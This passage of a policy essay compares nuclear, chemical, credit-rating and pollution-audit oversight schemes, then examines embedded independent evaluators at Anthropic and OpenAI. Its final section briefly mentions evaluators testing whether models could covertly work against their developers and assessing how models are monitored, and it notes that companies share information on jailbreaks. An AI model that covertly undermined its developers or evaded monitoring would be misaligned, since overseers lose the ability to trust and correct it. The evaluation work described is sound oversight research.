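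INPO has support from insurers and the government. A federal law makes reactor owners share the cost of compensating the victims of a serious accident, so they in effect insure one another. The commentator Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, does its own inspections and can shut a plant down.

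In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits this arrangement with transforming nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The book draws on well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how people in the industry thought INPO worked but can't show what would have happened without it.

### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO had much less influence at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter, which Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC on the company's behalf.

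In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline and told the chief executive. A year later they rated the plant 5, the lowest grade on INPO's scale at the time, and Pate wrote to him that standards were "unacceptably low". Senior managers reacted defensively, so Pate sent another letter. In April 1986 INPO sent a team back to check progress, and Pate met the chief executive privately. The rating rose to 4 that autumn. The NRC was worried too, and its chairman also met the chief executive in private.

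On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after receiving reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses the company later interviewed alleged that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep, and that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights there.

INPO's inspectors had recognised the poor management, but Pate later wrote that the operators' behaviour was worse than the company had told INPO. Six engineers from General Electric exposed this behaviour. The company had hired them in late 1986 to work alongside the operators on each shift. They complained to the company's managers without success and then went to the NRC. They saw what visiting teams had missed, which is also an argument for placing inspectors inside AI companies.

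Even the shutdown did not persuade the company's leaders that they were at fault. INPO rated the plant 5 again in September 1987. At the next exit meeting, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

Pate then bypassed him and sent the January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board, with copies for every director. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior management for it. He also asked the company to give copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. The insurer already received INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of coverage, but that evidently hadn't been enough to change the company.

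Within weeks the company told the NRC that its senior managers accepted full responsibility. NRC chairman Zech (1988) wrote that a restart would require substantial changes at all levels of the company. The chief executive, J. L. Everett, signed the company's restart plan in February 1988, but Joseph Paquette had replaced him by the time of a later NRC meeting about the restart. Pate's letter had told the board that replacing operators and rearranging managers would not solve the problem. The shutdown was probably the greater pressure, since the company couldn't run the plant without the NRC's permission.

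In the earlier condition, *p* × *L* > *c*, the chance that INPO would notice poor management (*p*) was high. But the loss that followed (*L*) was small as long as the criticism mainly reached an executive who didn't accept it. Pate raised *L* by taking the criticism to people who could dismiss the executive or keep the plant closed.

### Should the ratings be secret?

INPO doesn't publish its ratings, so people living near the Peach Bottom plant had no way of knowing that it had received the lowest rating more than a year before the shutdown. They bore much of the risk, and if they had known, they might have pressed the company or the NRC to act sooner.

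Defenders of secrecy usually argue that staff will admit mistakes to inspectors only if nobody can use the admissions against them. That fear is reasonable. In *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert quotes Pate's description of an embarrassment to the nation. But confidentiality did not make Philadelphia Electric candid. The company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation, and relented only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

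Secrecy is easier to accept when a regulator makes its own inspections. In June 1986 the NRC criticised Peach Bottom's management in much the same terms as INPO, so the authorities knew about the basic problem despite INPO's silence. INPO could also publish each plant's overall rating while keeping interviews and detailed findings private. Residents would then know where to direct their questions, though utilities might argue harder over every rating.

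### What Responsible Care asked of chemical companies

The chemical association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required certain practices without setting targets for their results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could choose by how much and could arguably comply by using less office paper.

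Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. A board member told them that the association's approach was a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox examined data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Around 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers used a federal register in which plants report their releases of toxic chemicals, and weighted each chemical by how small a spill would require emergency action. A pound of arsenic, for instance, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's weighted emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of its size in the same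 branch of the industry.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were also more likely to join. Economists call this adverse selection, where a scheme attracts the participants who harm it most. A heavy polluter gains from membership if outsiders can't tell it from a cleaner company and assume that all members act responsibly.

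However, polluters may have joined to get help, or members may have reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirtier companies were joining the programme in large numbers after 1990 or that cleaner ones were leaving.

### Did members improve?

In King and Lenox's main comparison, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because few companies joined or left during the study. They were therefore more confident that the programme had failed to speed up members' improvement than that it had slowed their improvement.

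The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining by using the circumstances of a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join the programme but shouldn't directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. The method fails if the company develops cleaner equipment for New Jersey and also installs it in Louisiana.

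An early version of the study found no reduction in pollution per employee, and in some calculations an increase of 7–9%. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals roughly four years of that decline. The change between versions suggests that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

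The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Using a similar method, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66. Both estimates suggest the programme reduced accidents, but they differ so much that its effect is very uncertain.

Members may have had more reason to prevent accidents than to reduce routine pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas few people notice a gradual release of chemicals. After Bhopal, accidents were also the greater threat to the industry's shared reputation.

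### The effect of outside certification

The association changed the programme in the 2000s. When the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, reported King and Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005 the association also required every member to have its management system certified by an accredited outside auditor. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

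Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. But the certificate covers the system a company uses to set and check its goals, not the level of pollution (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

Two studies compared members and non-members before and after the change.

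| What researchers measured | Plants | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of membership on pollution | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | 15.9% higher |
| Effect of membership on accidents | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |
| Effect of certification on emissions | 821 | 1996–2010 | No statistically clear effect |
| Effect of certification on accidents | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | No statistically clear effect |

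The third result comes from the final version of the certification paper (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), and the fourth from *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018). Both studies could have missed a small benefit. Certification may also have had little to add, because by 2002 federal and state rules already required about 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

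Research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which certified plants cut pollution more than others did. Managers may make better use of an audit they want, and those plants had chosen to seek a certificate, whereas Responsible Care's members had to get one to stay in their trade association.

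The industry publishes more favourable figures. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2% as more plants reported them. It doesn't compare members with non-members, so the figures don't show what the programme contributed.

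### Why INPO seems to have worked better

INPO sent experts to inspect plants, while Responsible Care originally relied on companies to assess themselves. A poor INPO rating could also bring consequences from outside the industry. King and Lenox, summarising Rees, describe the NRC as a "gorilla in the closet" that could punish companies that ignored INPO. They add that there were fewer nuclear companies than chemical companies, and that regulation reduced competition between the nuclear companies. A utility that spent money on safety was therefore less likely to lose customers to a careless rival.

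Adverse selection was also less of a problem, because every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, including the bad ones. That may be changing, since Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. TerraPower, which is developing new types of reactor, has joined, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

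However, the contrast between the two programmes is less certain than it looks. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every utility joined, leaving no similar plants for comparison, and because the NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island. Responsible Care looks worst on pollution, which was never INPO's main concern. Accidents are a closer comparison, and Responsible Care may have reduced them considerably even without inspectors.

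### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Leading AI developers founded their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Its members' high scores on the 2023 White House pledges suggest that they were among the more careful companies in their industry, unlike the early members of Responsible Care.

The Forum's main joint safety mechanism is an exchange of information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement by March 2025. They share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists:

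- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data
- threats, such as the people who might attack or misuse a model and the methods they use
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

| | INPO | Responsible Care | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it inspect members? | Yes, and it monitors data between visits | Outside auditors have done so since 2005 | It has announced no inspections |
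| Does it rate them? | Yes, from 1 to 4 | No, but auditors certify their management systems | It has announced no ratings |
| Who sees the results? | Chief executives and insurers, and sometimes the regulator | Members publish some environmental data | Members share information on threats, with no assessment of one another |
| Can it expel them? | A plant outside INPO would struggle to get insurance | Yes, but it had expelled nobody by 2000 | It has announced no expulsions |

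The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls the three activities in its title "distinct, complementary tools" and warns that a mechanism that confuses them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. Separating information sharing from oversight is sensible, because a company that has just found a dangerous jailbreak should be able to warn its rivals quickly, without first working out whether the warning amounts to an admission of fault.

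But warnings help only if the companies that receive them act on them. In March 1986, operators at Peach Bottom made an error with the reactor's control rods. Similar errors had already happened at other plants, and Pate complained to the company's chief executive that it had not trained its operators on those errors. INPO could raise the matter because it examined how members ran their plants. If an AI developer ignored a warning from another member of the Forum, the others might never find out.

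The Forum would find it hard to copy INPO. Its members compete directly for customers and staff, and would be reluctant to let rivals' engineers inspect their models. King and Lenox note that competition law also often limits how far a trade association can punish its members. INPO's inspectors had the support of an insurer that asked for their reports and a regulator that could close a plant. The Forum has no comparable support. It also covers only part of the industry. When researchers scored the White House pledges, six of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks were not members, so stricter Forum rules would not have applied to them.

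## Credit ratings and pollution audits: advisers paid by those they judge

American nuclear utilities pay for INPO, but a utility that dislikes its rating can't switch to a more lenient inspector. Most auditors have competitors, and in the auditee-pays model, the party being judged chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Companies choose their financial auditors this way, bond issuers choose credit rating agencies, and AI developers will choose their auditors under the White House Accord. Defenders usually say that reputation keeps auditors honest, because nobody would pay for the opinion of one known to lie.

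### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor has 20 clients, each worth $1,000 in future fees, and one of them deserves a harsh report. A harsh report would halve the chance of keeping that client, so it would cost the auditor $500 on average. A lenient report would keep the client, but if someone exposed it, the auditor would lose the whole business, worth $20,000. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss from leniency is $1,000, so the harsh report is more profitable. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is only $200, and an auditor who cares only about money will write the lenient report. The two choices are equally profitable at 2.5%.

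That break-even point depends on how much of the auditor's business the client brings.

| Auditor's clients | Cost of a harsh report | Loss if exposed | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal clients | $500 | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| 20 equal clients | $500 | $20,000 | 2.5% |
| One client that brings half of a $20,000 business | $5,000 | $20,000 | 25% |

Honesty is also harder to sustain when many clients deserve harsh reports. If all 20 clients do, and each is worth $1,000, an honest auditor can expect to keep ten of them, worth $10,000. An auditor who is lenient with everyone keeps $20,000 if no report is exposed and loses everything otherwise. With a 3% chance of exposure for each report, the lenient auditor has a 54% chance of escaping and can expect about $10,900. Leniency therefore pays, although a single lenient report would not have paid at the same 3% risk.

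These figures are based on the assumption that exposure ruins the auditor. Exposure may do much less harm if every competitor is just as lenient, and clients who only want to pass may prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

### How credit ratings gained force

A credit rating is an opinion, expressed as a grade such as AAA, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody began selling ratings to investors in a printed volume in 1909. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that his ratings changed bond yields, the returns investors demand, although no regulation referred to them. Investors evidently followed the ratings because they found them informative.

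Regulators later gave ratings legal force. From the 1930s, American officials used the grades in "recognized rating manuals" to decide which bonds banks could hold, and insurance regulators adopted similar tests. In *A New Law for the Bond Rating Industry*, the economist Lawrence White (2007) sets out a less charitable interpretation, that regulators were delegating their own judgements about which bonds were safe to private companies.

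In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, linked the capital brokers must hold to the ratings of their bonds. According to Financial History (2015), the SEC feared that firms would turn to unreliable rating agencies, so it created a list of recognised ones and immediately put Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch on it. A history published by the Mercatus Center says the SEC added only four more agencies over the next 25 years and never published its criteria. By the end of 2000, mergers had left only the original three.

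At about the same time, in the early 1970s, the agencies began to charge bond issuers instead of investors. Investors who hadn't bought the rating books had been able to get the grades from those who had. An issuer now paid for a grade that many investors needed to comply with regulations, whether or not they trusted it. This weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputation.

The agencies call their ratings opinions. White suggests they prefer the word because it makes them sound like publishers, whom the US First Amendment protects. An agency could defend a rating in court as free speech while a bank treated the same rating as a condition for buying a bond.

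### Standard & Poor's changes its payer

Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference to test whether the payer affects the rating. It compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, because if the economy had made bonds safer after 1974, both agencies should have raised their ratings.

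When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, such as issuers with weaker credit.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a full category. In their summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues estimate that this increase cut a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices, which gave issuers a reason to care about their ratings.

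The study shows that ratings rose, but not that they became less accurate. Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh when investors paid, since bond buyers benefit from lower prices. The SEC's new list also appeared during the period and may have changed how the rating agency worked. But neither explains well why ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest.

### Mortgage securities and the agencies' defence

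Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages, and they were slow to lower those ratings when the loans went bad. Some evidence that this was more than honest error comes from inside one agency. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. The agency's team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. The size of the gap between the teams also predicted later downgrades.

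Another study they cite, by Strobl and Xia, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Former Moody's employees told the official inquiry into the crisis that managers pressed staff to focus on revenue and market share after the company listed its shares. This suggests that pressure from shareholders may have added to pressure from issuers.

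The agencies' supporters reply that a rating business depends too heavily on investors' confidence to risk it for any single fee. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes this argument but notes that several studies have found that ratings depend on who pays. White (2009) gave a better defence of the model in testimony to the Senate, pointing out that the agencies had charged issuers since the early 1970s and the serious problems came decades later.

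The worked example suggests how both sides could be partly right. Thousands of companies issue corporate bonds, so an agency could usually afford to lose one company's business. Mortgage securities came from a much smaller group of banks, each of which brought many deals and could take them all to another agency. These securities were also new and complicated, so an agency could expect a generous rating to go unnoticed for years. An agency could therefore have been fairly honest about corporate bonds and much less honest about mortgage securities under the same payment model.

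White puts more of the blame on regulators. He argues in *Markets* that regulators virtually guaranteed that the agencies' mistakes would have serious consequences by requiring financial institutions to use ratings. That explains why the mistakes did so much damage, but not why they so often favoured issuers.

### What happened to proposals for reform

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which issuers had to pay for ratings upfront. An issuer that shopped around for the best grade would then also have to pay the agencies it rejected, but it could still choose which agencies to ask.

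The law professor John Coffee (2010) argued that piecemeal measures could not remove the conflict. Among other alternatives, he considered making investors pay for ratings again, so that agencies would have to compete for their favour. White noted in 2009 that three smaller recognised agencies still charged investors. However, investors can now get shared ratings without paying even more easily than they could in the 1970s.

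In 2010 the Senate voted for a different proposal, an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which issuers of mortgage securities and similar products would still pay for ratings, but a board would choose the agency. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC did not adopt it, though two of its advisory committees were still examining the payment model shortly before the 2020 pandemic. The Act also required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Yet the Federal Reserve again used ratings from the recognised rating agencies when it decided which company bonds it could buy during the pandemic, according to the Progressive Policy Institute.

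Reformers of financial auditing had a similar experience. In 2002 three former SEC chairmen supported a rule that would have forced companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors paid by their clients, so they tested one themselves.

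### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit by an outside firm. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The court added safeguards, such as barring auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowing the regulator to revoke their certification for false reports.

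Few people believed the reports. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors had apparently not taken all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system and left the others under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

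- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
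- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

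| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) rather than very low ones, which might have looked suspicious. If plants had been keeping their pollution just below the limit, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

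The reform changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reformed system. This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives determined what they wrote more than their characters did.

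### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the reformed system. For organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The drop could be larger than the legal limit of 30 because many plants were far above that limit.

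Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and Duflo and colleagues found no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the estimated reduction. When they capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches the regulator's pattern of punishment, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

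Auditors became more honest because of how the researchers hired, paid and checked them, but plants cleaned up only because honest reports could lead the regulator to penalize them. If nobody acts on audits of voluntary commitments, better auditors may make reports more accurate without changing what companies do.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The trial can't show how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each measure separately, and they thought some would fail alone. An auditor who received higher pay but faced no checks could keep the extra money or return it to the plant as a discount. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring rewards, which could offset the effect of back-checks. An assigned auditor who was paid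 too little would have to skip some measurements.

In the worked example, random assignment removes the $500 cost of a harsh report, because the client can't switch auditors. Back-checks raise the chance that a false report will be exposed. Together they make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting, though a plant could still offer a bribe.

The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other reforms, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no similar jump at the other plants. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system, perhaps because they realised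 that someone might check those plants too.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from less pollution, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so a permanent system would need another source, such as a charge on every plant.

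Reputation had some value even in this market, since a separate study by the same researchers found signs that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices. But it was not nearly enough to keep most reports truthful. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation may work better where a few large firms dominate, although they add that even very concentrated American markets have failed to produce reliable reports without regulation.

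### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Governments and professions usually respond to conflicts of interest by requiring advisers to disclose them, which is much cheaper than creating a new payment system. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes this requirement. Medical guideline authors, for example, are supposed to disclose their conflicts so that readers can decide how far to trust the advice.

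*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest works. Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar they could not examine closely, after an adviser who had seen it better sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told some volunteers about this conflict of interest.

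Disclosing the conflict led advisers to exaggerate more, and volunteers who knew about it did not discount the advice enough. As an invented example, suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the volunteer guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28, and the volunteer, now more suspicious, subtracts $3 instead of $1 but still guesses $25, which is further from the truth.

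Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerated. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can inflate it to compensate. Advisers may also feel morally free to give biased advice once the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports later experiments by the same researchers on both explanations. Other experiments found that people who learn of a conflict of interest may trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. A patient whose doctor has admitted a financial interest, for example, may worry that rejecting the recommendation will seem like accusing the doctor of dishonesty.

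Later experiments give conflicting results on how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that disclosure did less harm in some experiments that added realistic features such as feedback, penalties and social norms. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Bias is harder to spot in a doctor who sincerely prefers a sponsor's drug. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has some interest in defending them, but the distinction between lying and sincere bias is reasonable.

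Competition may help in some markets. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and that requiring it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Relying on competition is more plausible when the client wants the truth, as someone guessing the value of a jar does. The plants in Gujarat wanted a passing report, and competition for their business made the auditors less honest.

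Disclosure also did little to improve credit ratings or pollution audits, because everyone already knew who paid. Investors still relied on ratings of mortgage securities. The regulator in Gujarat, by contrast, hardly used the audits because it distrusted them, so even an honest auditor's report had little effect.

### The Exxon footnote

A judge can also refuse to use research after learning that an interested party paid for it. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil off Alaska. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a wrongdoer rather than compensate a victim. The award had been cut to $2.5 billion by the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008). The Court reduced it to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation for the victims' losses, partly because punitive awards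 were so unpredictable.

Several academic studies seemed to support that reasoning. Researchers had given many mock juries the same imaginary case to see how much their awards varied. Justice David Souter cited these studies in a footnote but wrote that because Exxon had partly funded the research, "we decline to rely on it."

According to Mauro (2008), in *Souter Causes Stir With Footnote in 'Exxon' Case*, two groups had cited the studies in briefs without mentioning who paid for them. Jeffrey Fisher, the lawyer for the Alaskan fishermen, had not pointed out the funding either. But the studies disclosed it, which is probably how the Court found out. Disclosure worked here because an attentive reader looked for it and acted on it.

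Fisher said that Exxon had set out to "seed the academic literature" as the case moved through the appeals courts. The sociologist William Freudenberg described a company that asked him for papers critical of punitive damages, and he told Mauro that Exxon was trying to shape the academic literature. Exxon's lawyer called that an overstatement and said the company had never stopped anyone from writing what they wanted. Both accounts could be true, because a company can influence a body of research by choosing which scholars and questions to support, without changing anyone's results.

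Some law professors thought the footnote was unfair to the researchers. One of the researchers, Cass Sunstein, had said in 1999 that he received only travel expenses for his study and kept editorial control. Even so, he told Mauro that Souter was right not to rely on work that a party to the case had partly funded. Exxon's lawyer pointed out that the Court had cited some of the same research favourably in 2001, so its refusal to rely on such work was not a settled rule.

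Refusing to rely on a study avoids the problem that Cain and colleagues identified, since the reader doesn't have to guess how much to discount it. The drawback is that some of the rejected research may be sound. This mattered little to the Court because it had independent evidence from a study based on records that researchers had gathered directly from state court clerks. That study found that the typical jury's punitive award was 0.62 times the compensation, but the average was 2.9 times because a few awards were enormous. A judge without such evidence would have to choose between research that an interested party had paid for and no research at all.

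## Independent evaluators of AI companies: who pays, chooses and publishes

The Supreme Court had other evidence, so it could set aside the research Exxon had funded. Outsiders assessing how safely an AI company trains its models seldom have that choice, because the company holds most of the evidence. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to internal information. By December both companies had made their first arrangements, on terms that varied widely between evaluators.

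On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever its rivals did. According to Reuters, he also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match the pledge, and OpenAI said soon afterwards that assessors should have "editorial independence".

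Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, the non-profit that helped to spread safety frameworks in 2023, had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' underlying architecture.

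Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. However, Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The six can't share what they learn, even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

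METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can insist on redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing information.

These terms belong to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

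Accenture, a consulting company, is also working with Anthropic through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The work includes testing what models can do, trying to make them misbehave, and assessing whether they act as intended. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate, which appears to apply to Accenture. Checking a newcomer's work for errors makes some sense, but a right to correct errors would have been enough for that, and a right of approval also lets Anthropic block an accurate report.

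### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the purpose of each:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and separately assess how OpenAI monitors its models.
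- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026, cited earlier as thezvi) quotes them at length. An Apollo team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will list the questions the team couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

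The terms are stricter for anything Apollo learns by talking to staff. If an engineer mentions that her team ignored a warning about a model, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the findings. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but readers can't tell from a refusal whether the missing statement was trivial or alarming.

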